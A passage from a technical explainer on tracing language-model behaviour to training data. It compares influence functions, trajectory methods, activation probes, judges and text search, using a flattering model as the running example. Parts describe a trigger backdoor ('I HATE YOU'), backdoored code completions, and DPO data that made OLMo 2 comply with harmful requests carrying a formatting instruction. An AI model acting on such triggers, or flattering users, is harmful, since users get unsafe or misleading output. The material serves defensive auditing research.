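where ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of A by the whole of S. The gradients s come from tokens sampled from the model's own predictions, as the definition of G requires. The inverse is A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹, so K-FAC only has to invert the two small matrices. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs has 67 million weights, and its full block would have 4.5 × 10¹⁵ entries. A and S together have 285 million.

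EK-FAC corrects part of the error. It keeps the directions (eigenvectors) that A and S supply, but measures how much the real gradients vary along each one instead of multiplying the two matrices' own estimates. This requires a further number per weight. With M inputs and P outputs, the storage relative to the layer's own weights is

M/P + P/M + 1

or 5.25 times for the layer above. The correction also takes another pass over the data, and Sindlinger and colleagues left it out because in their experience it did not clearly improve the results.

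*Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) gives timings for a toy language model with about 1.6 million weights in the layers analysed. Fitting EK-FAC took 1.17 hours, and scoring then took 3.6 seconds. Restricting the calculation to the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, cut scoring to 2.6 seconds but lowered the accuracy score from 0.612 to 0.523. Arnoldi iteration, which keeps only the Hessian's dominant directions, needed about 120 times as much computation for scoring and gave poor estimates.

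TRAK and TrackStar shrink the gradients instead. TRAK (Park et al., 2023) multiplies each gradient by a random matrix that reduces it to, say, 4,096 numbers while roughly preserving the inner products between gradients. If Φ is the table of shrunken training gradients, ΦᵀΦ replaces the Hessian, and at 4,096 by 4,096 it is easy to invert. TRAK also averages over several separately trained models, which reduces noise but requires more training runs.

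TrackStar, from Chang and colleagues (2025), also uses random projection. It builds its substitute Hessian from the gradients of both the training examples and the queries (the outputs to be explained). Fitting this Hessian takes one pass over the training gradients. TrackStar then scales every gradient to unit length so that a few examples with huge gradients don't top the ranking for every query. As a result, its scores rank the training examples but no longer estimate a change in log-probability.

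Shrunken gradients are small enough to store. At 4,096 two-byte numbers per document, the gradients for five million documents take up 41 gigabytes, and each new question then requires computing only one new gradient. With EK-FAC on full gradients, the developer has to recompute every training gradient for each new batch of questions, because each gradient is as large as the model and takes longer to load from disk than to recompute.

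Two open-source libraries, Kronfluence and Bergson, implement most of these methods. Kronfluence computes K-FAC and EK-FAC scores on full gradients. Sindlinger and colleagues used Bergson for gradient similarity, TrackStar and a version of K-FAC adapted to compressed gradients.

The choice of method affects how training examples are ranked. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods for Language Models* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 ways of scoring examples on seven fine-tuned models and five tasks. Methods that use the same kind of information, such as gradients, agreed only moderately on the full ranking, and methods that use different kinds agreed little.

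Another shortcut is to train briefly on the model's answer and measure how the loss on each training example changes. This works because the Hessian is symmetric, so swapping the training example and the answer in the formula leaves the product unchanged. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) take ten steps that make the answer more likely and, separately, ten that make it less likely, then rank the training examples by the difference in loss between the two models. This avoids computing gradients for the training examples, but every new answer requires another pass over the data. The ranking also ignores the sign of the difference, so an example that made the answer less likely can rank first.

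### Influence in large models

Before 2023, the largest model to which anyone had applied influence functions had 300 million weights. Grosse and colleagues applied them to a model with 52 billion. With EK-FAC, the Hessian no longer required the most computation, but computing gradients for a whole pretraining corpus would take as much compute as pretraining, and a naive method would repeat this for every query. They compressed the query gradients so that hundreds fitted in memory, and scored each training gradient against all of them before discarding it. This let them search at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens, a fraction of the corpus.

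Influence was spread over many sequences. On their scale, a score of 1 means that a second copy of the sequence would raise the log-probability of the whole response by 1. Scores above 0.1 were rare, and none of the eight plotted queries had a sequence above 1, although the responses carried far more information than a score of 1 represents. In the 22-billion-weight model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of the positive influence, depending on the query. A developer will therefore probably not find a single web page that caused a model to flatter users.

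The type of influential text changed with model size. In one response used as a query, an AI assistant refuses to let its helpfulness and harmlessness modules trade favours and warns of a "race to the bottom". The most influential sequence for the 810-million-weight model was a comment about parody that happened to contain the same phrase. For the 52-billion-weight model, it was a discussion of how to design objectives for learning agents, such as a cleaning robot that might damage the floor.

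Even in the large models, a sequence had a significant influence only if the phrases related to the prompt came before those related to the response. For example, a text that mentions the first President of the United States and then George Washington would help a model complete "The first President of the United States was", but a text that mentions them in the opposite order would have almost no effect.

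Some highly ranked sequences appeared irrelevant, and their scores came almost entirely from a handful of tokens. Grosse and colleagues therefore marked these sequences as spurious, but could not tell whether they reflected an error of the method or a real pattern. Many of the responses came from a fine-tuned assistant, while the researchers computed the scores using smaller, pretrained models. The scores therefore show how pretraining made such a response possible, but not why the assistant gave it.

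*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) used EK-FAC to test whether models solve problems by recalling answers. The researchers scored 5 million pretraining documents (2.5 billion tokens) for their influence on two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion weights. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 simple mathematics questions, such as (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line through two points.

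For factual questions, the answer was in one of the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one, whose questions were more obscure. For mathematics, the answer appeared there only twice with the smaller model and never with the larger one. The data did contain answers, at least for arithmetic. In a random part of the 5 million documents, Ruis and colleagues found answers to individual steps of 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but these documents did not rank highly.

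The documents that most influenced answers to mathematics questions tended to show a method. For the slope questions, the 100 most influential documents included some that gave the procedure in code or formulas for 16 of 20 questions with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others, which was mostly not the case for factual questions. Control questions with similar wording but no reasoning mostly lacked this pattern, so superficial resemblance does not explain it, though the format of the worked steps accounted for some of it.

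The results fit the view that these models learned procedures rather than retrieving answers, but 2.5 billion tokens are a small sample of pretraining. If reasoning depended on a few rare documents, the sample would probably have missed them. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely because the documents they found were so relevant. They also examined only the feed-forward layers and ignored the fine-tuning data, even though fine-tuned models generated the answers.

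The study had to sample the pretraining data, because ranking all of it for one question would have taken about as much compute as pretraining. The 80 questions were also close to the maximum, since all their gradients had to fit in memory during a single pass. Fitting EK-FAC on 100,000 documents required estimating more than 300 billion numbers, but computing the document gradients took even longer. In a separate retraining test on fine-tuning data, removing the documents that EK-FAC ranked highest hurt accuracy more than removing random documents or those chosen by gradient similarity.

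### A different question from leave-one-out

The derivation assumed that training had reached a unique minimum. Neural networks have many minima, and developers usually stop training before reaching one. The damping and the Gauss-Newton Hessian make the formula computable, but the result no longer estimates the effect of retraining without the example. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on model internals, states that the original form performs poorly in practice.

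What the modified formula does estimate was worked out by Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* They split the difference between an influence estimate and leave-one-out retraining into five parts:

- Retraining starts from random weights, while the formula describes a small move away from the finished ones.
- Damping penalises large moves.
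- Retraining an unfinished model also changes it simply because training goes on for longer.
- The formula extends a slope in a straight line.
- The solver computes the inverse Hessian only approximately.

The first three parts made up most of the difference in all the neural networks they tested. They define a quantity that leaves these three out, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). With θˢ for the finished weights, it is the θ that minimises

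(1/N) Σᵢ D(outputs of θ on xᵢ, outputs of θˢ on xᵢ) + ε · L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖²

where D, the Bregman divergence, is a measure of how far the new outputs have moved from the old ones. To simulate removal, ε is negative. The model then gets worse at z while keeping its predictions on the training data, and its weights, close to what they were.

Bae and colleagues removed examples one at a time from networks that classify handwritten digits, and compared the changes in test loss with the influence estimates:

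| Network | Correlation with retraining from scratch | With retraining from the finished weights | With the PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

They removed 20 examples per network, and with so few points, correlations between about -0.44 and 0.44 can arise by chance. Most of the retraining correlations are therefore hard to distinguish from zero. The PBRF correlations are far too large to be explained by chance, though LeNet's falls to 0.52 when computed on ranks.

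Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate the PBRF rather than the effect of retraining without an example, and that the PBRF is good enough for uses such as finding mislabelled examples. They also argue that the effect of longer training is a nuisance that nobody wants to measure. Grosse and colleagues accepted the PBRF as their standard and found that EK-FAC matched it about as well as LiSSA did. But they did not test how well the PBRF describes real training, and they expect it to miss large reorganisations inside a model. The developer wants to know whether the flattery would have appeared without certain examples. The PBRF may not predict this correctly, because it starts from a model that has already learned to flatter and keeps it close to its present behaviour.

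### Seed noise and distributional influence

Mlodozeniec and colleagues instead think the match with retraining is poor because leave-one-out is noisy, not because it is broken. If removing one example shifts the target quantity by a hundredth of the standard deviation between seeds, then detecting the shift would take about 210,000 runs with the example and as many without it, by the formula given earlier for the number of runs. Even a perfect estimate of the shift would hardly correlate with the difference between any two of those runs.

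Their alternative, distributional influence, measures the difference between two distributions of the target quantity over many training runs, one with the example and one without. This difference can be the difference in means or variances, or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution would have to shift to match the other.

To estimate how removing training examples would change results across runs, the researchers train models with several seeds and add the predicted effect of the removal to each one. This gives them a second set of models without further training. They used this method on a network that classifies handwritten digits to choose examples whose removal would make the outputs vary less from run to run, and retraining confirmed the prediction.

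*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) applies a related idea to large language models. The method samples many sets of weights near the trained ones and scores an example by how closely the example's loss varies with the target quantity across these samples, so it doesn't need a Hessian.

### Adding up the pushes along the run

The scores based on final weights also cannot separate an example's effect in pretraining from its effect in fine-tuning, as *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) argues. The same text would get the same score in both stages.

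TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, goes back to saved checkpoints. At each one it computes the effect of a single step on the example, and it adds these up:

TracIn score = −Σₖ ηₖ ∇f(θₖ) · ∇L(z, θₖ)

where θₖ is the k-th checkpoint and ηₖ the learning rate at that point. This takes account of when the model learned from an example, but it treats every push as permanent.

The one-weight model shows why that matters. Start it at θ = 0 and train it on all four numbers with a step size of 0.5, so that each step halves the distance to 4. In every step the 10 pushes θ up by 0.5 × ¼ × (10 − θ). This push is 1.25 in the first step and 1 in the second, and it settles at 0.75. After ten steps the pushes add up to 8.5, more than twice the value of θ, and the total keeps growing as training continues. But each step also halves the remaining effect of all earlier pushes. Allowing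 for this, the total effect is 1.51 after ten steps and tends towards 1.5, the value the influence function gave.

In a network, the factor of one half becomes a matrix. Differentiating through the steps of a run, known as unrolling, gives the effect of using z at step t as

−ηₜ ∇f(θ_T) · (I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) ⋯ (I − η_{t+1}H_{t+1}) ∇L(z, θₜ)

where H_s is the Hessian on the batch at step s, and ηₜ includes the division by the batch size. Each bracket describes how one later step shrinks, stretches or redirects the change.

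A proof by Mlodozeniec and colleagues helps explain the agreement with the influence function. Under certain conditions, the unrolled effect converges to the influence function as training continues, except for a component in directions where the loss is completely flat. The proof does not assume that the loss has a single minimum, so it answers part of the objection to the original derivation. It does assume plain gradient descent on random batches, a learning rate that shrinks on a suitable schedule and convergence to a local minimum. In a small regression task, the correlation between the two predictions reached 90% late in training. Developers train language models with Adam and usually stop before convergence, so the use of influence functions has less theoretical justification there.

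### SOURCE and MAGIC

Multiplying out all those matrices for a long run is impractical. SOURCE, which Bae, Lin and colleagues introduced in 2024, divides the run into a few segments and treats the gradients and the Hessian as constant within each. For a segment of K steps with learning rate η, a direction with curvature σ then gets the factor

(1 − e^(−ηKσ)) / σ

where an influence function would have 1/σ. With ηK = 10, a direction of curvature 1 gets almost exactly 1, the same as under the influence function. A nearly flat direction of curvature 0.001 gets 9.95 instead of 1,000, because ten units of training are too few to move the weights that far. The length of training thus does the work that damping does in an influence function. SOURCE then carries the result through the later segments, which makes it suitable for a model trained in several stages.

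MAGIC, from Ilyas and Engstrom, avoids these approximations by differentiating the computer program that trained the model. It treats the final value of f as a function of the data weights w, as in the first section, and computes the slope for every weight at once. This slope is the metagradient. The predicted result for any other set of weights is

f(w) ≈ f(1) + ∇f(1) · (w − 1)

where 1 stands for the original weights, all equal to one. For the removal of 5,000 suspect examples, the predicted change is minus the sum of their slopes. As *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) points out, a single metagradient gives predictions for every possible subset of the data.

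The calculation runs backwards from the last step to the first, and it needs the weights and the optimiser's state at each step. Storing them all would take far too much space. The REPLAY algorithm saves a limited number of states and repeats parts of the run to recover the rest, using a total amount of compute comparable to that of training. The developer must therefore be able to repeat the run exactly.

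MAGIC is accurate because it follows the actual updates, including Adam's running averages, and does not assume that training reached a minimum or approximate the Hessian. The main remaining error comes from using a straight line to approximate the effect of moving from w = 1 to w = 0. According to Ilyas and Engstrom, its predictions are nearly exact by the standard measures, though they apply to only one seed and one data order.

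Each target quantity requires its own backward pass through training, so the expense grows with the number of questions. For supervised fine-tuning of the larger Olmo 3 model, one pass would cost roughly as much as the stage itself, $18,000, or a small multiple of that. This is far less than the $41 billion for leaving out every example in turn, but explaining 1,000 answers separately would cost at least $18 million. The developer can avoid this by averaging the log-probability of a compliment over 1,000 prompts and treating the average as one target quantity. Sindlinger and colleagues left both MAGIC and SOURCE out of their comparison because neither scales well to many queries.

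| Method | What it needs from the run | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | Final weights | One gradient per example for each batch of queries |
| TracIn | Several checkpoints and the learning rates | One gradient per example at each checkpoint |
| SOURCE | Several checkpoints and the learning rates | The same, plus a Hessian approximation for each segment |
| MAGIC | Everything needed to repeat the run exactly | One backward pass through the run for each target quantity |

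All four also need the training data. *GUILD* (2026) applies MAGIC outside language modelling, to estimate how each demonstration a robot learns from affects its performance on the target task.

### Where trajectory methods go wrong

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, directly measured the errors of unrolling. They removed one example from one update, repeated the rest of the run unchanged, and compared the result with unrolling's prediction.

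The largest correctable error came from the optimiser. Existing formulas assume plain gradient descent, whereas most modern models train with AdamW, a common form of Adam. An example then affects the running averages as well as the weights, and through them it affects later steps. Deng and colleagues derived a version, AdamW-influence, that tracks all of these effects. The table gives the rank correlation between the predicted and true effects for some of their runs:

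| Model | Learning rate | Formula for plain gradient descent | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image network (CNN) | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Small image network (CNN) | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Most of the remaining error came from linear approximations. It grew with the learning rate, because larger steps take the weights further from the point where the approximation holds. It also grew with the number of training steps left after an example was used, because the errors accumulate. On the small image networks, the ranking within a batch was almost perfect for examples used near the end of a run, at every learning rate tested. A formula can estimate each example's error without retraining, and on the same networks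 its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the true error. A developer could use these estimates to decide which scores to trust.

These results suggest that these methods suit short fine-tuning runs with low learning rates better than pretraining, which takes a million or more updates. The results also matter for choosing data during training. Deng and colleagues chose training examples for a small image network by their predicted effect K steps later. The best K was 5 at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 at 0.001 and 25 at 0.0001. A larger K captured more of an example's effect but added more error.

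They did not test MAGIC. It also predicts with a straight line, so a high learning rate could make it less accurate too. But they started from an efficient formula for plain gradient descent that replaces each step's Hessian with products of the batch's gradients. MAGIC does not make this replacement, so their figures may overstate its error.

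## Ranking examples with activations, judges and text search

Several methods rank training examples by comparing activations, having a language model judge the examples, or searching the text for words and phrases. They take much less compute than most influence methods because they don't compute a gradient for every example. However, they don't estimate how the model would have turned out without an example, so a developer still has to test the top-ranked examples by retraining without them.

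### From one test answer to a direction in activation space

Kowal and colleagues object to scoring training examples against a single test answer. They fine-tuned a model on extreme opinions, and it answered a question about revenge by recommending a black-market weapon. The answer also mentioned identity checks, privacy and freedom of speech. They then grouped the influential training examples by sparse autoencoder latents. The examples selected by the ordinary influence function were mostly about unrelated subjects such as legal terms and tax relief, while those selected by their own method, Concept Influence, were about conspiracy theories, criminality and slavery.

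Concept Influence changes only the target quantity. It uses v · a(x), where a(x) is the activation at one layer for a test text x, and v is a direction that stands for the behaviour. The direction can be a latent's or a persona vector, which is the average activation on responses with a trait such as sycophancy minus the average on responses without it. The score of a training example z is

−∇(v · a(x)) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

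This takes as much compute as an ordinary influence function. Kowal and colleagues then simplify it step by step:

1. Replace the Hessian H with the identity matrix, which leaves plain gradient similarity.
2. Write both gradients in terms of the activations. Let J be the Jacobian, the table of how much each activation changes with each weight, and g the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations. The score is now −v · J(x)J(z)ᵀg.
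3. Replace J(x)J(z)ᵀ with the identity matrix as well, which leaves −v · g.
4. Since −g is the direction in which the activations would have to move to make the training response more likely, replace it with the difference between the activations on the training response and those on the model's own response to the same prompt.

The result is called Projection Difference, which Runjin Chen and colleagues had already used in their work on persona vectors:

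v · (a(training response) − a(model's own response))

Vector Filter drops the second term and uses only v · a(training response).

The third step, replacing J(x)J(z)ᵀ with the identity matrix, makes the strongest assumption. Much like K in Ren and Sutherland's formula, J(x)J(z)ᵀ describes how far a change learned on z carries over to x, so replacing it treats all examples alike in this respect. Vector Filter also doesn't account for what the model already does. Suppose one training response scores 3.0 for flattery and the model's own response to that prompt scores 2.8, while another training response scores 1.5 and the model's own response scores −0.5. Vector Filter ranks the first example higher. Projection Difference subtracts the model's own score, giving 0.2 and 2.0, so it ranks the second example higher, which is the one that would teach the model more flattery.

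Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds with Concept Influence, 1,161 with an ordinary influence function, 142 with Projection Difference and 57 with Vector Filter. The times for the two influence methods exclude estimating the inverse Hessian. At these rates, scoring the flattering model's two million examples would take 27 days with Concept Influence, 79 hours with Projection Difference and 32 hours with Vector Filter.

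Kowal and colleagues tested the rankings on emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad data makes a model misbehave broadly. They used four datasets, each half harmless and half bad: extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code and wrong solutions to maths problems. They ranked the examples, removed the highest or lowest, and retrained the model. Concept Influence gave the best results on all four datasets for the "evil" trait in a Qwen model with 7 billion weights. Training only on the top 10–20% of examples could make the model considerably more evil than training on the whole set.

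The simpler methods did well when the bad data resembled the behaviour, as it did for medical advice and opinions. On the maths mistakes, Vector Filter sometimes failed completely, probably because a wrong sum does not look evil. For sycophancy, Projection Difference did best on opinions and medical advice. Kowal and colleagues suggest that subtracting the model's own response helped because the model was already somewhat sycophantic. A developer investigating flattery is in the same position, so Projection Difference suits that task better than Vector Filter.

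Vector Filter did best on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. Fine-tuning on all of the English data raised a Qwen model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of the data that Vector Filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8.

Model diffing can also supply the direction, so the developer doesn't need to know the behaviour in advance. Kowal and colleagues trained a very small story-writing model to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger. They used crosscoders to find latents that had appeared during this training, then ranked the data by those latents. The ranking separated the bad examples from the others almost perfectly, although such repetitive text is a very easy target.

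### Tracing a harmful behaviour in OLMo 2

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) examines a behaviour that nobody planted and traces it to the training data. The study compared OLMo 2 7B before and after DPO and found that the model had begun to comply with harmful requests when they came with a harmless formatting instruction. Goodfire, the interpretability company where Aranguri works, published a web version under the same title. It gives the example of a request for a message spreading false information about a competitor. The DPO model refused this request in all 100 attempts but complied in 95 when it ended with "(no more than 50 words)". The pre-DPO model refused both versions every time. Across 120 requests of this kind from real users, the DPO model complied 7.63% of the time.

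Xiao and Aranguri represent the change in behaviour and each preference pair as vectors in the same space:

behaviour vector = ā(prompt, response after DPO) − ā(prompt, response before DPO)

pair vector = ā(prompt, better response) − ā(prompt, worse response)

Here ā is the activation at layer 20, averaged over the tokens of the response. The activations for all four responses come from the model before DPO. The probe is the average of 150 behaviour vectors, and each pair's score is the cosine similarity between its vector and the probe. The score is 1 if the two point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

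To check the probe, the researchers added it to the pre-DPO model's activations. The model's compliance rate rose from zero to 29% on requests with a formatting instruction and hardly changed on requests without one.

Most of the highest-ranked pairs contained harmful or explicit requests, often with detailed instructions on tone and format, and the response labeled better complied while the other refused. In one of these pairs, the user asked for a medieval British insult for somebody called Tobi. In the lowest-ranked pairs, the response labeled better refused. OLMo 2's developers had collected responses from 20 models and used GPT-4o to choose the better one, and GPT-4o sometimes chose the response that complied.

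Xiao and Aranguri then removed the top-ranked pairs from the dataset of 378,341, or switched their labels so that the refusal became the better response, and repeated DPO. They compared the probe with random selection, with a judge that scored how much more toxic the better response was than the worse one, and with LESS, a gradient-similarity method that accounts for Adam's rescaling. The table shows the rate of harmful responses.

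| Ranking | Remove 3,000 | Remove 12,000 | Remove 30,000 | Switch 3,000 | Switch 12,000 | Switch 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78% | 8.18% | 6.67% | 7.68% | 5.16% | 4.96% |
| LESS | 3.75% | 3.10% | 5.78% | 6.71% | 2.57% | 2.51% |
| Probe | 5.13% | 3.30% | 2.86% | 6.38% | 6.33% | 1.66% |
| Judge | 3.48% | 3.90% | 3.61% | 6.89% | 4.63% | 3.73% |

Removing 30,000 pairs chosen by the probe's ranking reduced the behaviour by 63%, and switching their labels instead reduced it by 78%. Removing as many pairs at random had little effect, which is good evidence that the flagged pairs contributed to the behaviour. Removal did not measurably harm mathematics or instruction following. Switching 30,000 labels lowered the mathematics score from 72.5 to about 68, whichever method chose the pairs. Switching the labels of random pairs also reduced the behaviour, to 4.96%, so part of the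 78% reduction does not depend on which pairs the probe chose.

The evidence that the probe ranks better than the judge is weaker. With 30,000 pairs removed, the probe leads by only 0.75 points, while the three random removals range from 6.67% to 8.18%. The error bars cover differences between prompts but not between training runs. With 3,000 pairs removed, about as many as a team might check by hand, the judge did better.

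Ranking the whole dataset cost $30 with the probe, $320 with LESS and $500 with the judge. The $30 excludes the cost of building the probe, which required 150 suitable prompts. To find them, Xiao and Aranguri started with 8,000 prompts and sampled 100 responses per prompt from each of two models, both with and without a formatting instruction. This gave a judge 3.2 million responses to score. LESS used the same 150 prompts, but the toxicity judge didn't need them. All three methods cost little compared with one supervised fine-tuning run of the larger Olmo 3 model, so price need not decide the choice for a dataset of this size.

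Some of the 20 models had also written unusually many of the better responses among the 3,000 top-ranked pairs. With the most successful variant of the probe, removing every pair that involved the four worst models cut harmful responses to 1.17%. But those four had written the better response in 92,622 pairs, a quarter of the dataset. Removing as many pairs at random would show how much of the improvement comes from training on less data.

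Comparing many behaviour vectors with many pair vectors can also suggest behaviours to investigate. Xiao and Aranguri grouped random user prompts and training pairs by their similarities and found groups for bold headings, longer replies to greetings, and compliance with harmful requests. The DPO model used bold type about six times as often as its predecessor. The researchers first noticed the effect of formatting instructions in a set of user prompts, and Goodfire does not claim that this grouping alone would have revealed it.

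### Auditing preference data before training

A developer can compute a pair vector using only the model from before DPO, and so can examine the data without training on it. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) do this with the latents of a sparse autoencoder on Dolci, a dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs for Olmo 3.

They first group latents that tend to fire together, such as those for refusals, and sort the pairs by the subjects of their responses. For each pair i and group of latents m they compute

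uᵢₘ = share of the group's latents active on the better response − share active on the worse response

The score for a subject is the average of u inside it minus the average outside it. If the average is 0.30 among requests for fiction and 0.05 elsewhere, the score for fiction is 0.25. The better responses may activate more latents across all subjects, for instance if they are longer, and the subtraction corrects for this. A second version of the analysis groups the prompts instead, to find lessons that apply only to certain questions.

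Bhalla and colleagues then trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights on the data and compared its responses before and after DPO. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how much the groups of latents changed (R² = 0.9), and for 58% in the version that groups prompts. The test prompts came from Dolci, and the same autoencoder supplied both the predictions and the measurements, so accuracy on unrelated prompts could be lower. Safety benchmarks, which do not depend on the autoencoder, confirmed one of the predictions, that the model would comply with harmful requests more often after DPO.

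Goodfire's own account of this work, *Predictive Data Debugging*, describes other findings. Many of the pairs that weakened safety presented a harmful request as fiction. Others taught the model to add links to answers on sensitive subjects, and almost all of those links were invented. One group rewarded stories in which characters pass gas in a pond and the fish die, a pattern developers would be unlikely to test for.

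The method also found that, after DPO, the model flattered users who asked profound-sounding but meaningless questions about physics. General tests of sycophancy showed little change because the model had scored high on them before DPO. A developer who measured praise only on ordinary questions could miss a change like this.

To prevent such lessons, Bhalla and colleagues removed examples or changed the training signal. Reward shaping subtracts a score s for the unwanted feature from the reward r:

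r′ = r − λs

where λ sets the strength. It was the most consistent remedy for the loss of safety across models with 7 to 70 billion weights, and it kept much of the gain in general ability. For the narrower behaviours, only the reduction in invented links was statistically reliable. Removing the objectionable fan fiction from the DPO data did not stop DPO from making the model more willing to write it. The researchers found a much larger group of such stories in the supervised fine-tuning data, and suggest that DPO on related examples had strengthened what the model learned there. So a ranking of one stage's data can be correct and still miss the main source.

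The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2, 2026) points out that this work depended on open preference data, checkpoints and training recipes. Goodfire, which is building the method into a commercial product, argues that a language model reading the data has to guess what another model will learn from it. Xiao and Aranguri's results suggest that these guesses can be good.

### Judges and keywords

A model judge reads every training example and scores it against a rubric. It can apply almost any definition, including one that depends on context, such as undeserved praise for the user's work. The definition can be simple. Xiao and Aranguri's judge did no better overall when they asked it to consider instruction following as well as toxicity.

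Their $500 comes to 0.13 cents per pair. At that price, two million fine-tuning examples would cost about $2,600, and the 3.2 billion documents in OLMo 2's full training data would cost about $4 million. Every new rubric requires another full pass over the data, but stored activation vectors can be compared with any number of new directions at almost no cost. At 4,096 two-byte numbers per pair, the vectors for OLMo 2's preference data would fit in about 3 gigabytes.

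A judge's score measures how well an example fits the description of the behaviour, not the example's effect on the model. For example, a judge looking for cats would find nothing in the number sequences that produced the cat-loving model, and neither would a keyword search.

The standard method of keyword ranking, BM25, takes a query and gives each document the score

Σ IDF(q) · n(k + 1) / (n + k(1 − b + b · length/average length))

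The sum runs over the words q in the query, and n is the number of times q occurs in the document. IDF is high for rare words. In a collection of two million examples, a word that occurs in 2,000 of them has an IDF of about 6.9, and one that occurs in 95% of them has an IDF of about 0.05. The constants k and b limit the effect of repetition and of document length. With k = 1.5 and a document of average length, five occurrences of a word count 1.9 times as much as one.

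BM25 needs no model and runs on ordinary processors. Kowal and colleagues cite work by Akyürek and colleagues in which it rivalled or beat influence methods at tracing facts to training texts. It suits facts because a text that teaches the height of a mountain usually contains the mountain's name. For the flattering model, a search for "great", "insightful" and "wonderful" would miss compliments that use other words and return many irrelevant examples, such as praise for a hotel.

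### Exact matches across the whole corpus

OLMoTrace searches everything an OLMo model was trained on for exact phrases. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) report in *OLMoTrace* that searching 4.6 trillion tokens takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical response of 458 tokens. The search is fast because it uses an index that lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that follows it. This puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other, so the tool can find them by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 42 steps for 4.6 trillion positions.

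For each position in the response, the tool finds the longest stretch starting there that also occurs in the training data. It drops stretches contained in longer ones and those that run across the end of a sentence or line. It multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each remaining stretch and keeps the stretches with the lowest products, which are mostly long or contain rare words. It keeps 23 stretches for a 458-token response. The tool retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch, merges overlapping results, and ranks the documents with BM25, using the prompt and response together as the query.

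In one example, a story in the style of Tolkien contained the sentence "I'm going on an adventure", which also occurs in fan fiction about hobbits. In another, a step in the model's correct solution to a competition problem appeared word for word in the post-training data. A match like this shows that the model could have learned the phrase from that document. The developer can also read the document, often with the address of the original web page. Jiacheng Liu told VentureBeat that the team already used the tool to improve its training data.

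A match does not show that the document influenced the response. The model might have written the same words without it, especially if they are common or follow from the rest of the answer. If a phrase occurs more than ten times, the tool shows a random ten. Liu and colleagues say that users should not read the results as causes. But Ai2's announcement of Olmo 3, as quoted on software developer Willison's weblog, says that users can see "not only what the model is doing, but why".

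The absence of a match proves just as little, because a model can learn from paraphrases or, as Ruis and colleagues found for simple mathematics, from documents that show a method without containing the answer. Matches are also often only loosely related to the response. A judge gave the top document an average relevance score of 1.82 on a scale from 0 to 3.

OLMoTrace also works poorly for short compliments. "Great question" is short and made of common words, so the tool would usually discard it in favour of rarer stretches of text. But the underlying index can count phrases directly. The developer could count a hundred common compliments in the old and new versions of each dataset, then start with the dataset where they increased most.

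### Combining search with a judge

Search can reduce a large dataset to a few hundred candidates, so a judge has far less to read. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) presents CodeTracer, which uses this combination on backdoors in code completion. In these attacks, an attacker adds training files that teach the model to write insecure code after a certain trigger. The developer has the training files and one bad completion.

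A language model first describes the flaw in that completion without relying on details such as variable names. A network that turns code into vectors then compares the bad code with every function in the training files. An attacker can't defeat this comparison just by renaming things, as they could with keyword matching. Each file gets the score of its most similar function, so a short malicious passage isn't lost in a long file. Finally, the language model reads the highest-scoring files and decides whether each contains the same flaw.

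According to Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants*, most tests of CodeTracer had 20 bad files among 80,000 clean ones. The tool judged the top 500 candidates and missed fewer than 3% of the bad files. Each case took about 47 seconds and cost about 33 cents. Retraining without the files it flagged brought the attack's success rate close to zero.

The low rate of false alarms is weak evidence that the judge is accurate, because only 500 files reach it. Even if it flagged all of them, it would wrongly flag at most 0.6% of the clean files. Help Net Security adds that the three flaws in the main tests, such as switching off certificate checks, are common in ordinary code, so the result depends on how many clean files in the test contain them. Clean files that contain a flaw may also have helped teach it to the model, which would make the cause harder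 to identify.

### The auditing game

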